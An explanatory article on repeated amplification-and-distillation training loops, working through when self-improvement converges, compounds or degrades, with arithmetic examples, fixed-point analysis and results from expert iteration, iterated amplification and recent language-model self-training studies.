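# When repeated amplification and distillation compounds, converges or degrades

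## What is an amplify-then-distill loop, and what can happen when it is repeated?

An amplify-then-distill loop trains a machine-learning model on improved versions of its own output. The first step, amplification, gets better behaviour out of the model by giving it more computation or information. Examples include letting it reason for longer, drawing many answers and keeping the best, searching through possible moves, splitting a problem into parts, and adding tools or context. The second step, distillation, trains the model to produce the amplified system's output directly. These two steps make up a round, and the next round starts from the newly trained model.

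Suppose a language model solves a programming exercise on 5% of its tries. It writes 64 answers, and a checker runs each one against a set of tests and picks one that passes. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the 64 is right is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Training then makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer on its first try. This training step is called distillation, and its aim is to keep the higher success rate without generating 64 answers every time.

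Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In the example, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is 96%. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran almost exactly this loop on Google's PaLM 2 language models. The models wrote 64 programs for each coding problem, and the researchers used test cases to remove the wrong ones. They kept at most ten correct programs per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. For each mathematics problem, the models made 32 attempts, which the researchers checked against the known answer.

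A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or a question to an answer. Here it is usually a neural network, and it usually assigns a probability to each possible action. A verifier is whatever determines which outputs are good enough to train on. In the coding example, the tests are the verifier. A verifier can also be a proof checker, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), a majority vote among the samples, or the model's own judgement.

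The idea appeared in three places in 2017. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described a version called expert iteration, in which a slow tree search serves as the expert at the board game Hex, a fast neural network learns to copy the search's moves, and the improved network guides the next search. Google DeepMind independently used the same approach to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, took the Go program as a model for training AI on tasks where nobody can write down a score to maximise. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) formalised this as iterated amplification, in which a human breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer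 them, the human assembles a final answer, and the model learns to give that answer directly. Unlike expert iteration, which needs an outside objective such as winning the game, iterated amplification has no standard for a good answer other than the way the human divides and recombines the work.

Such loops are now common enough in language-model research to have their own surveys. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated process in which each round depends on and amplifies the results of earlier ones. This definition includes cumulative progress, but simple arithmetic can help us think about whether progress accumulates in practice.

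### The arithmetic of one round

The gain is how much better the amplified system performs than the model inside it. According to Anthony and colleagues, two factors control how fast their loop learns. The first is this gain, the performance gap between the network and the search it guides, which limits how much the network can improve in one round. The second is how close the newly trained network's performance comes to that of the search it copies.

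In Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, a network trained on about 400,000 positions to imitate a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against it, so the network had essentially matched the search's playing strength without doing any searching itself. When they put the network back inside the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games, giving the next round a stronger player to imitate. Distillation doesn't always transfer all of the search's strength, though. Anthony and colleagues point to an earlier attempt on Atari games in which the network remained much weaker than the search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 moves.

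Training can also weaken abilities the model already had. For the distillation step, Singh and colleagues compared retraining the original model in every round with continuing to train the latest one. Both methods scored about the same on the coding benchmark that supplied the training problems, but retraining the original did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training set. The continuously trained model had lost some general ability, which was not visible in its score on the first benchmark.

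The loss in a round therefore has two parts: the portion of the gain that distillation fails to transfer, and the damage it does to earlier ability. Put together:

**next ability = present ability + (share of gain transferred × gain) − damage**

Without the amplification step, the gain is zero and the middle term vanishes. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that when a model is trained on its own unfiltered output, the best possible successor is a copy of that model. Ability then at best stays the same, and any damage lowers it.

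### Four runs of the same loop

Let c stand for ability on an arbitrary scale, starting at 0, and let the gain be 100 − c/2, so that amplification adds less as the model gets better. Something like this happens with the 64 programs. A model that is right on half its tries has a pass@64 of practically 100%, a gain of 50 points; at 95% there are only 5 points left to win. (At the bottom of the scale the pattern reverses. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a pass@64 of about 6%, so there is little to gain there either. The straight line is a convenience.)

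With a share of 0.6 and damage of 20, the first round produces a gain of 100, of which 60 is kept. Subtracting the damage leaves 40, so c rises from 0 to 40. The second round produces a gain of 80, of which 48 is kept, and after damage c rises by 28 to 68. The third round brings c to 87.6. The increases shrink each round (40, 28, 19.6), and c settles near 133.

A fixed point is a level of ability that another round leaves unchanged. At 133, the amplifier still adds about 33 points, but distillation transfers 20 of them and damage removes 20, so the model's ability stays the same. A loop can therefore stop improving the model while the amplified system is still clearly better, and the fact that extra search helps does not prove that more rounds would. Without damage, ability would keep rising to 200, where the amplifier adds nothing. This is the ideal case, in which a policy's own amplifier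 can no longer improve it, and it is what Christiano meant when he wrote that AlphaGo Zero "converges towards a fixed point" of its search.

If we raise the damage to 70 and keep everything else the same, the first round transfers 60 and loses 70, so c drops to −10, then to −17, and levels out near −33. A negative number means only that the model is worse than it was at the start. The fall stops because, in this formula, the amplifier adds more to a weaker model. This isn't guaranteed in real systems, where a model that almost never produces a correct program leaves the checker with almost nothing to pick.

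If the gain instead stays at 100 however good the model gets, and damage is again 20, every round adds 40 and the formula sets no limit on the total. If the gain grows with ability, say as 100 + c/2, each round adds more than the one before.

| Gain | Damage | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − c/2 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 68 | 87.6 | 101.3 | settles near 133 |
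| 100 − c/2 | 70 | 0 | −10 | −17 | −21.9 | −25.3 | settles near −33 |
| 100, constant | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | rises by 40 a round |
| 100 + c/2 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 92 | 159.6 | 247.5 | rises ever faster |

A loop converges when the improvement from round to round shrinks to zero and ability settles at a fixed point, as in the first row. It degrades when ability falls over successive rounds, as in the second row, or falls after an initial rise. It compounds when gains build on one another and continue throughout the rounds observed, as in the last two rows. This last label covers only the rounds observed because every loop is run for a limited number of rounds, and a few rounds early in a long rise can look much like the third row.

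No row of the table can rise and then fall, because each sequence moves in only one direction when the share, the damage and the gain formula are fixed. A reversal means that something besides c has changed. For instance, if damage starts at 20 and increases by 20 a round, the first row becomes 40, 48, 33.6. Singh and colleagues saw a reversal in their coding scores, which peaked after the first round and then slipped, while their mathematics scores kept rising slightly, to 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. They suspected overfitting, since the coding set had 2,342 training problems against 7,500 in mathematics, and scores on the training problems kept rising.

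### Gains that add up and gains that grow

People use "compounding" for both of the last two rows of the table, and much of the disagreement about these loops comes from people meaning different rows. In the third row, each round keeps the earlier gains and adds the same amount again. In the fourth, each round adds more than the one before, because amplifying a better model produces a larger improvement.

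Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the looser usage in *Beyond Self-Consistency*. In their amplification step, a language model solves a mathematics problem repeatedly, each time with its previous solution in view. Their distillation step trains the model towards the later solutions. They write that the gains "compound across updates", and they prove an idealised version of the claim, that after n perfect updates the model's first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1.

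This accumulation has a ceiling. If each re-solving corrects a wrong answer with probability f and makes a right one wrong with probability b, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), however many times the model tries. Wu and colleagues measured f at 3.8% and b at 2.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model on two competitions from 2026. The model started at 54% accuracy, and these rates give a ceiling of about 65%. Perfect updates would bring the first attempt to that limit faster but would not change it. In the table's terms, the theorem describes a loop that converges.

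Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, uses a much stricter definition, under which a loop compounds only if its gains accelerate or the trained model solves more than the original could with a large number of tries. He calls anything less "amplification", which is confusingly also the usual name for the first step of every round. He had a small language model write short text-transforming programs, checked them with an exact interpreter, and retrained the model on the ones that worked. Over four independent runs, pass@8 on the easier tasks rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8.

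Improvement slowed in every run, so by Strozzi's standard nothing compounded. By the looser standard, it is still unclear whether gains on the harder tasks compounded, because all four runs were still improving when the experiment stopped. Two rounds are too few to distinguish a slow approach to a fixed point from sustained improvement, and Strozzi lists the small number of rounds among the study's limits.

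### Why one number is too few

The recurrence treats ability as a single quantity, c, but in Strozzi's experiment ability rose by one measure and fell by another. On the easier tasks, in the run he examined most closely, two rounds of training raised pass@8 from 46% to 53% but lowered pass@64 from 68% to 61.5%. Training had made the model's usual solutions more frequent and its rare ones rarer. Whether c went up or down therefore depends on how many tries the measurement allows. For a loop that amplifies by drawing 64 samples, pass@64 is the performance of the amplified system, so training narrowed the gap between the model and the amplified system partly by making the amplified system worse.

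This narrowing does not always happen. When Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their largest model, the trained version was ahead at every number of samples they tried, and its lead was usually largest with a single sample.

The formula also assumes that c determines how much the amplifier can add, yet two models with similar unaided scores can gain very different amounts from amplification. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of their model on solutions from the original model throughout, and another on solutions that the copy itself produced as it improved. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 70.8% on its first attempt and 74.4% after ten rounds of re-solving, while the second rose from 72.5% to 83.3%. The second copy's gain was three times as large, although c was nearly the same, because training had improved its ability to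 revise as well as its ability to answer. On a second competition, HMMT, both copies gained 4.8 points, so the loop can strengthen the amplifier but does not do so reliably.

Developers can also change the amplifier from outside between rounds, by giving it a larger search, a new tool or a better checker. In the worked example, this means changing the gain formula partway through. If the 100 in 100 − c/2 is raised to 150, a loop that had flattened out near 133 starts climbing again, towards 233.

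## What determines where the loop settles?

With a gain of 100 − c/2 and damage of 20, the worked example settled near 133. With a gain of 100 + c/2 it rose ever faster. To see why, write a round as a map, a formula that takes the ability before the round and gives the ability after it. At a share of 0.6, the two maps are

**next c = c + 0.6 × (100 − c/2) − 20 = 0.7c + 40**

**next c = c + 0.6 × (100 + c/2) − 20 = 1.3c + 40**

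The first map has a fixed point at 133.3, where the output equals the input. A model 10 points below it is 7 points below after one round and 4.9 after two, because each round multiplies the distance by 0.7. The second map has a fixed point at −133.3, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.3. A model that starts at 0, above that point, keeps rising, while a model that starts at −150 falls to −155 and then to −161.5.

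The multiplier is the slope of the map. If the slope at a fixed point is between −1 and 1, nearby models move towards the point and it is stable. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, they move away and the point is unstable. A negative slope means each round overshoots the fixed point. A curved map's slope varies, so the test uses the slope at the fixed point and applies only to models that start close to it.

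A curved map can have several fixed points, and the starting model can then affect where the loop settles. Suppose an increasing map has an unstable fixed point, which nearby models move away from, and a stable one higher on the scale. The unstable point acts as a threshold. A model that starts slightly above it climbs to the stable point, and a model that starts slightly below it declines.

### A threshold that comes from too little data

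*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives a map of this kind for a loop with an error-free verifier. In each round, the model answers n questions once each, the verifier keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them. Let x be the model's accuracy on a single try.

With an unlimited supply of kept answers, the new model could copy their distribution exactly, and because those answers are all correct, any model would reach 100% accuracy in one round. This doesn't happen in practice, so Liu, Dong and colleagues include the size of the training set in the formula. A standard statistical bound limits the new model's error rate on the kept questions to A/√(number of kept answers), where A = √(2 ln(N/δ)), N is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and δ is the risk that the bound fails.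 A model with accuracy x gets about nx of its n answers past the verifier, so the bound is roughly A/√(nx).

The formula needs two corrections. Kept answers come mostly from questions the model finds easy, so the error rate on them understates the error rate on the whole set. Liu, Dong and colleagues assume that the model's success rate on each question is at least a fraction c of its average accuracy, except on a small share γ of questions. They then divide the error by c and count the γ questions as lost. The other correction covers bad luck in the draw, which can leave fewer than nx answers, so they subtract a small margin s from x. The result is

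**F(x) = 1 − γ − A / (c × √(n(x − s)))**

and with high probability the accuracy after the round is at least F(x).

If γ and s are zero and k = A/(c√n), then F(x) = 1 − k/√x, and a fixed point satisfies x(1 − x)² = k². The left side rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4/27 at x = 1/3, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the equation has two solutions in this range for any positive k below √(4/27), or about 0.385. With k = 0.2, they are about 0.044 and 0.772.

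| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 0.04 | below 0 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The slope is about 11 at the lower point, so a small difference near that threshold grows about elevenfold in one round. At the upper point the slope is about 0.15, so each round nearby removes about 85% of the remaining distance. The middle rows climb because a better model gets more answers past the verifier, which gives the next round more to train on. This feedback runs out because x cannot exceed 1, so the error term never falls below k.

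More questions lower k and widen the interval between the two fixed points. Quadrupling the number of questions halves k to 0.1, which moves the points to about 0.010 and 0.894. Cutting the number to a quarter doubles k to 0.4, which leaves no fixed point, so F falls from every starting value. Drawing several answers per question and keeping the first correct one also helps, because more questions yield an example and hard questions are better represented.

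### What the bound leaves open

F is a lower bound on accuracy, so when it falls from one round to the next, the guarantee weakens, but the model may still be improving. The fixed points, 0.044 and 0.772, also describe only this bound. A model that starts below 0.044 is not guaranteed to improve, but it still might, and a model can end above 0.772.

The numbers are also hard to connect to a real model. Liu, Dong and colleagues used 2,400 questions a round in their main experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With c = 0.5 and a 5% risk of failure, k would be 0.2 only if training chose among about 8,000 candidate models. A network with millions of adjustable parameters allows vastly more, which would make k so large that the bound guaranteed nothing. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the effective number of candidates is small, citing evidence that stronger models need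 fewer directions of change in fine-tuning. They compare theory with experiment by the direction of the trends, and the formula can't support a much more precise comparison.

Several other assumptions carry weight. The candidates must include a perfect copy of the kept answers' distribution. The bounds on c and γ must continue to hold as the model changes. The risk that some round breaks its guarantee adds up over the rounds. The verifier must make no mistakes, and Liu, Dong and colleagues leave noisy verification to future work. (Their easy-to-hard theorem, about the order in which to present questions, builds on the same map.)

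Their cleanest test used an artificial task, finding the length of the shortest path through a small network of points. By varying the difficulty, they gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model starting accuracies from 6% to 78%. On the hardest versions accuracy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, on the easiest it declined, and in between it rose and then levelled off well below 100%. The results on standard mathematics problems looked similar (accuracy in %):

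| Model and task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 2,400 questions | 27.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 600 questions | 27.5 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, easy DeepMind Mathematics | 18.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, easy DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The GSM8K scores are low because the prompts told the models to give only the final number. The same small Llama model gained 17 points when it started at 19% and nothing when it started at 3%. Drawing 16 answers per question instead of one raised Qwen3-8B's gain on GSM8K over three rounds from 3.2 points to 5.3.

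Most of these rows do not fit a map like F, however. F increases with x, so it can only produce a sequence that moves in one direction, and only Qwen3-8B with 2,400 questions does that. Both Llama rows rise and then fall by less than a point, which may be noise. Qwen3-8B with 600 questions fell from 27.5% to 21.6% and then began to rise, and Qwen3-32B fell and then recovered part of its loss. These recoveries are two points or less and may also be partly noise. If they are real, accuracy after one round does not by itself determine accuracy after the next. The first round of fine-tuning may do one-off damage that F does not include and that later rounds slowly repair.

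### How much the starting model matters

The starting model can also fix the limit directly, as it does in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty of strength β holds the model near the original one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that in an idealised version, the success rate p on a single question follows

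**next p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))**

where p₀ is the original model's success rate on that question. (The full formula adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Because the penalty always refers to the original model, p₀ enters every round and the start is never forgotten. With p₀ = 0.2 and β = 2, the success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.466, back to 0.405, and then to 0.409, close to where it settles. The slope at that point is about −0.09, hence the overshoot. Another stable point lies at practically 100%, but this start does not lead there.

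Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p₀, provided p₀ is neither 0 nor 1. He also uses the slope test to find how strong the penalty must be for the loop to settle near a given fixed point. In his experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K. He also tracked the success rate on a few individual questions. On some it quickly reached 100%, while on others it oscillated. It barely changed on questions the original model never solved, as the formula implies for p₀ = 0.

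In other analyses, the starting model matters less. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a model that grades its own answers, and its proof tracks a "condition number" that is large when the starting model is poor. Over repeated rounds, this number moves towards a single stable point and the influence of the start shrinks geometrically, even though a single round from a poor start would almost certainly fail. The analysis has no threshold for the starting model, probably because a self-grading model can score every answer it writes, however weak it is, whereas a weak model facing an outside verifier has almost nothing to train on. But a good condition number doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the model's own grades may be wrong.

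RL-STaR, which analyzes a loop that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, lies somewhere between the two. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, it proves that the loop converges to the best possible policy if the starting model is good enough, even if some incorrect reasoning steps get into the training data.

### The limit of repeated revision

The re-solving amplifier of Wu and colleagues uses no verifier, and its ceiling of f/(f + b) is the fixed point of a simple map. If the fix rate f (wrong answers corrected) and the break rate b (right answers spoiled) are constant, then

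**next accuracy = accuracy × (1 − b) + (1 − accuracy) × f = f + (1 − f − b) × accuracy**

This is a straight line with slope 1 − f − b, so it has only one fixed point. If f + b is at most 1, accuracy moves towards that point without overshooting. Revision improves on the first attempt exactly when it corrects more answers than it spoils, which means f × (1 − accuracy) is larger than b × accuracy.

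If f = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points from corrections and loses 2.5 to new errors in the first step. It rises to 62.5%, then to 70.6% and 75.9%, and approaches 85.7%. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so it falls towards the same limit. Answers still change at the limit, because in every step about 4.3% of them become right and 4.3% become wrong.

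A loop can also converge in a different sense, when the text it revises stops changing. In an experiment from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of the edits came in the first few passes, after which the text barely changed. This result measures the size of the edits, so it doesn't show that the final abstracts were good.

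Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the same recurrence on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from one revision, and the accuracy predicted from those rates closely matched the measured accuracy over five revisions. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of initial answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. All six ended at the same accuracy, as expected with a single fixed point. When they froze every answer as soon as it was correct, which sets b to zero, accuracy climbed towards 100%. A reliable checker therefore changes the limit that accuracy approaches over repeated revisions, which extra revisions alone don't do.

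The design of the revision prompt moves it too. Wu and colleagues compared four designs on Qwen3-4B, and the one with the highest fix rate had the lowest limit:

| What the model sees before it solves the problem again | Fix rate | Break rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, with no instruction to correct it | 3.8% | 2.0% | 65.4% |
| Previous final answer only | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.6% |
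| Full previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 49.6% |

A single pair of rates for a whole benchmark hides differences between questions. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines f and b for each problem separately, and on hard problems both can be small. If half the questions have f = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the other half have f = 0.02 and b = 0.01, and every first answer is wrong, average accuracy approaches a limit of 79%. But after ten revisions it is only about 54% and rises by less than a point per step, which looks like a plateau.

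Long runs do show such slow progress. Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through up to 80 revisions on nine competition problems that it could not solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. With several chains in parallel and a vote at the end, it solved five of them, including one it had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. The vote can succeed even where b exceeds f, because correct chains agree on one answer while wrong ones tend to give different answers. Voting over chains is therefore a different amplifier from a single chain, and it has a higher limit.

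### Perfect distillation reaches the limit sooner

Wu and colleagues distil this amplifier in two ways at once. In answer distillation, a frozen copy of the original model is given the student's first solution, and the student is trained to produce what the copy would write next, without being given that solution. In refinement distillation, the student is given its first solution, the frozen copy is given the revised one, and the student is again trained to match the copy. Answer distillation moves the student's first attempt one revision further along the chain, while refinement distillation adds one of the original model's revisions to each of the student's own.

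After n perfect rounds, then, the first attempt is worth the original model's attempt n + 1, and every further revision is worth n + 1 original revisions. The k-th attempt therefore comes after n + (n + 1)(k − 1) original revisions. That makes it the original model's attempt number (n + 1)k, which is Theorem 1. With f = 0.3, b = 0.05 and a start of 50%:

| Perfect rounds | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain from one revision |
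|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 62.5% | 75.9% | 13.4 points |
| 3 | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 points |
| 9 | 85.0% | 85.7% | 0.7 points |

Every accuracy in the table is one that the original model would reach by revising for longer, so none can pass 85.7%. The gain from one revision grows in the first round because the revisions themselves get stronger, so that round alone could make the loop appear to accelerate. Wu and colleagues add a third training term that also exposes the first attempt to the later solution. This makes the equivalent attempt number grow with the square of the number of rounds, but the limit stays the same. They also show that the training helps only if revision already helps the original model, so a model that starts above its limit would get worse.

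Replacing the frozen teacher with the latest model would not raise this ceiling, as long as the copying stayed perfect. Each round would double the number of original revisions packed into one step, to two, four and then eight, but the process would end up in the same place as if it made those revisions one at a time.

A selection step in which a checker blocks some of the harmful revisions would lower b and so raise the limit, f/(f + b). Imperfect copying lowers the limit. If each round of answer distillation also loses 2 points of accuracy, the limit drops from 85.7% to (0.3 − 0.02)/0.35, or 80%. The slope of the map makes the permanent loss larger than the loss in each round, a pattern that also appears in error bounds for policy iteration, the classical version of such loops. For his GRPO map, Mroueh proves that success stays close to the fixed point if the training errors from all rounds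 add up to a small total, which requires the errors to shrink as the rounds go on.

The proof assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others, and that answering and revising are independent skills. Of its assumptions, this is the most likely to fail in a useful direction, because a real network uses the same parameters for everything. In theory, refinement distillation by itself should leave the first attempt unchanged. When Wu and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B, first-attempt accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 65.0% to 69.4%. Training with all three terms on the AIME questions also raised the average on three other competitions from 48.6% to 51.0%. If training on some problems makes a model better at revising others, the rates f and b change, and so does the limit.

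### Did the Qwen3 experiments test the limit?

Wu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on questions from five mathematics competitions, separately for each competition and without the correct answers. They compared their method with five others that also use no labels. TTPO, the strongest of the five on average, trains towards solutions that agree with a majority vote. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The vote in the fifth row used as many generated tokens as ten revisions.

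| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first attempt | 34.8 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| After TTPO training, first attempt | 40.0 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| After Wu and colleagues' training, first attempt | 42.0 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| Original model, after ten revisions | 39.7 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| After TTPO training, majority vote | 44.7 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| After Wu and colleagues' training, ten revisions | 50.5 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

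The training clearly works, and the trained models still gain from revision. It is harder to tell whether they passed the original model's limit. On AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, the trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4% after ten revisions, above the original model's estimated limit of 65.4%. This should be impossible under Theorem 1, but the excess is only 2 points on about 60 problems.

The estimate of 65.4% is uncertain. Wu and colleagues note that their estimated limits come within 1.83 points of the accuracies they observed after ten revisions, but part of that agreement is automatic. Once accuracy is roughly level, corrections and new errors must cancel out, so f/(f + b) comes out near the current accuracy even if accuracy is still rising slowly. The rates also changed over the revisions. At constant rates of 3.8% and 2.0%, ten revisions should have taken the original model from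 53.8% to about 59%, but it reached 63.6%. Early revisions must have fixed more than later ones, as one would expect if the easy corrections come first.

The smallest model's results also suggest that the training did more than compress revisions. On AIME 2025, ten revisions lowered the original 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 37.8% to 36.7%, so there was no improvement to distil. After training, its first attempt still scored 44.7%. This is weak evidence because the competition has only about 30 problems, but it points towards changed rates, as do the gains on other competitions.

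The training was too short to settle the question. It ran for 100 updates of 32 questions each, using ordinary gradient steps that fall far short of the theorem's perfect rounds. The student practiced with answers of at most 1,024 tokens and no extended reasoning, while the tests allowed extended reasoning and up to 38,912 tokens. On the two competitions with an estimated limit, first-attempt accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.6%, about half the distance to the limit of 65.4%. This was still below what the original model reached with ten revisions, which ten perfect rounds would have matched. Accuracy was still improving during the run, and Wu and colleagues did not continue training until it stopped improving.

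## What did the theory of iterated amplification require for the loop to keep going?

Christiano's 2016 theory of iterated amplification requires only a way to rank policies, not the numerical scale of ability used by the maps in the previous section. Policy A ranks at least as high as policy B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation likely to arise. Some pairs can't be ranked, since one policy may be better at arithmetic and the other at giving advice.

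Christiano wrote A⁺ for the amplified version of A. In his running example, A responds in one second, while A⁺ is what a person can produce in a day with A's help. In that day, the person can make up to 86,400 consecutive calls to A, and can also think unaided or use other tools. Distillation then has to turn A⁺ back into something that takes little compute, such as a policy that a ten-layer neural network can implement.

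### Which policies the loop can reach

A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of cheap policies leads from A to C and each one is no better than the amplification of the one before:

**B₁ is no better than A⁺, B₂ is no better than B₁⁺, and so on up to C**

The words "no better than" allow for distillation to lose part of the gain. An obstruction splits the low-compute policies into a lower and an upper group, so that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces anything as good as a policy in the upper group. Whenever C is unreachable from A, an obstruction separates them. Its lower group contains A and every policy reachable from A, and its upper group contains all the others.

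Suppose the low-compute policies have levels 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60, and amplification always adds 15. A model at 10 amplifies to 25, which is enough to train the policy at 20, and from there the loop reaches 30. The amplified system then performs at 45, but no low-compute policy lies between 30 and 45, so the loop stops even though amplification still helps. The loop would continue if a stronger amplifier added 20, or if a larger network could represent a policy at 40.

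The example also shows that, under these definitions, the minimum starting ability depends on the target. The loop has to start at 50 or higher to reach 60, but it can reach 30 from a start of 10. Christiano hoped to start from a policy that outputs nothing. Amplifying that policy just means having a person work alone for a day, so the person supplies the minimum ability. A language model that trains on its own checked answers has no such person, so the model itself must start with the minimum ability.

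Christiano and colleagues wrote that collaboration between copies doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model has something better to imitate. By the arithmetic in the first section, this gain keeps the loop going only if the part that distillation transfers exceeds the damage.

Even perfect distillation doesn't remove the ceiling on what the loop can achieve. The first amplified policy uses only the person. The second uses the person and the first policy, so it is also equivalent to a large arrangement of the person's one-day sessions, as is every later policy. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit, much as AlphaGo Zero converges towards a fixed point of its search, and the loop can't produce any capability that the limit lacks.

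Christiano described a case in which an obstruction is easy to prove. Suppose his brain stores a random yes-or-no answer for every string of bits, he hears one bit per second, and nobody can learn the answers except by asking him. If amplification lasts N seconds, he can hear at most N bits. Let the lower group contain every policy computable from his answers to strings of at most N bits. Those answers are enough to simulate both his part in the amplification and all the calls to a model in the group, so the amplified policy stays in the group, and no number of rounds will produce his answer to a string of N + 1 bits.

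That wouldn't matter for random bits, but it would if the answers held something a policy needs to act effectively. Christiano also gives a less artificial example, in which people who have never seen calculus, and who each work for a single day, have to write a good textbook on general relativity. None of them can learn the subject in time, so the understanding would have to be spread over many sessions, but the sentences would still have to be correct. He thought this looked hard and did not offer a solution.

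### Why the system also has to become more reliable

Suppose a person answers a question by combining ten calls to a model, and one bad call is enough to ruin the answer. If each call fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the combination fails 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of the time. When it works, the combination may be far more capable than the model. But if distillation copies it faithfully, including its failures, the next round makes ten calls to a model that fails 9.6% of the time, and the failure rate rises to 63%. If the first model instead fails once in a million calls, the failure rate still reaches 9.5% after five rounds and 63% after six.

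Christiano worried about failures worse than ordinary mistakes. He modelled an unreliable agent as one that behaves well with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. He called lowering ε "reliability amplification" and considered it necessary for any loop that learns by imitation, unless the capability step somehow preserves reliability by itself.

The standard remedy in computing is to run everything three times and take the majority. With independent errors, the vote is wrong when two or three copies are wrong, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. At triple the cost, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. If the person takes such a vote for each of the ten calls, and distillation adds no errors of its own, the failure rate develops as follows:

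| Starting failure rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, no vote | 9.6% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 1%, vote of three | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |
| 5%, vote of three | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

The threshold is an error rate of about 3.5%. Below it, squaring the error reduces it by more than the tenfold multiplication increases it, and above it the loop fails even with the vote. So the theory implies that the starting model needs a minimum reliability as well as a minimum ability, and a more capable model is not necessarily reliable enough.

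Majority voting relies on good answers matching, but good answers to an open-ended request, such as writing an essay, often differ. Christiano therefore proposed that three copies of the agent talk for a while and each suggest an action. Each copy then approves or rejects every suggestion, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

The probability that two or more of the three copies are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If q is the chance that the bad copy's suggestion is then chosen, the overall failure rate is roughly 3qε. Choosing blindly among the three suggestions makes q equal to 1/3 and leaves the failure rate at ε, so any benefit depends on how well the good copies recognise a bad suggestion. If they reduce q to 0.1, the failure rate falls to 0.3ε. Christiano thought a constant-factor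 improvement like this was more likely than a reduction to ε², which was roughly the best case.

A constant factor may not be enough. Ten calls at 0.3ε each give about 3ε, so the rate still triples in every round, and the system has to apply the procedure about twice for each capability step. Each application also costs ability, because copies that spend their time arguing have less of it for the problem. Christiano put the balance into a condition. If a capability step adds Δ′ of ability and multiplies failures by R′, and a reliability step costs Δ of ability and divides failures by R, the loop can improve both when

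**Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R**

With R′ = 10 and R = 10/3, a capability step must add more than 1.9 times as much capability as a reliability step removes. He considered this condition plausible but far from certain.

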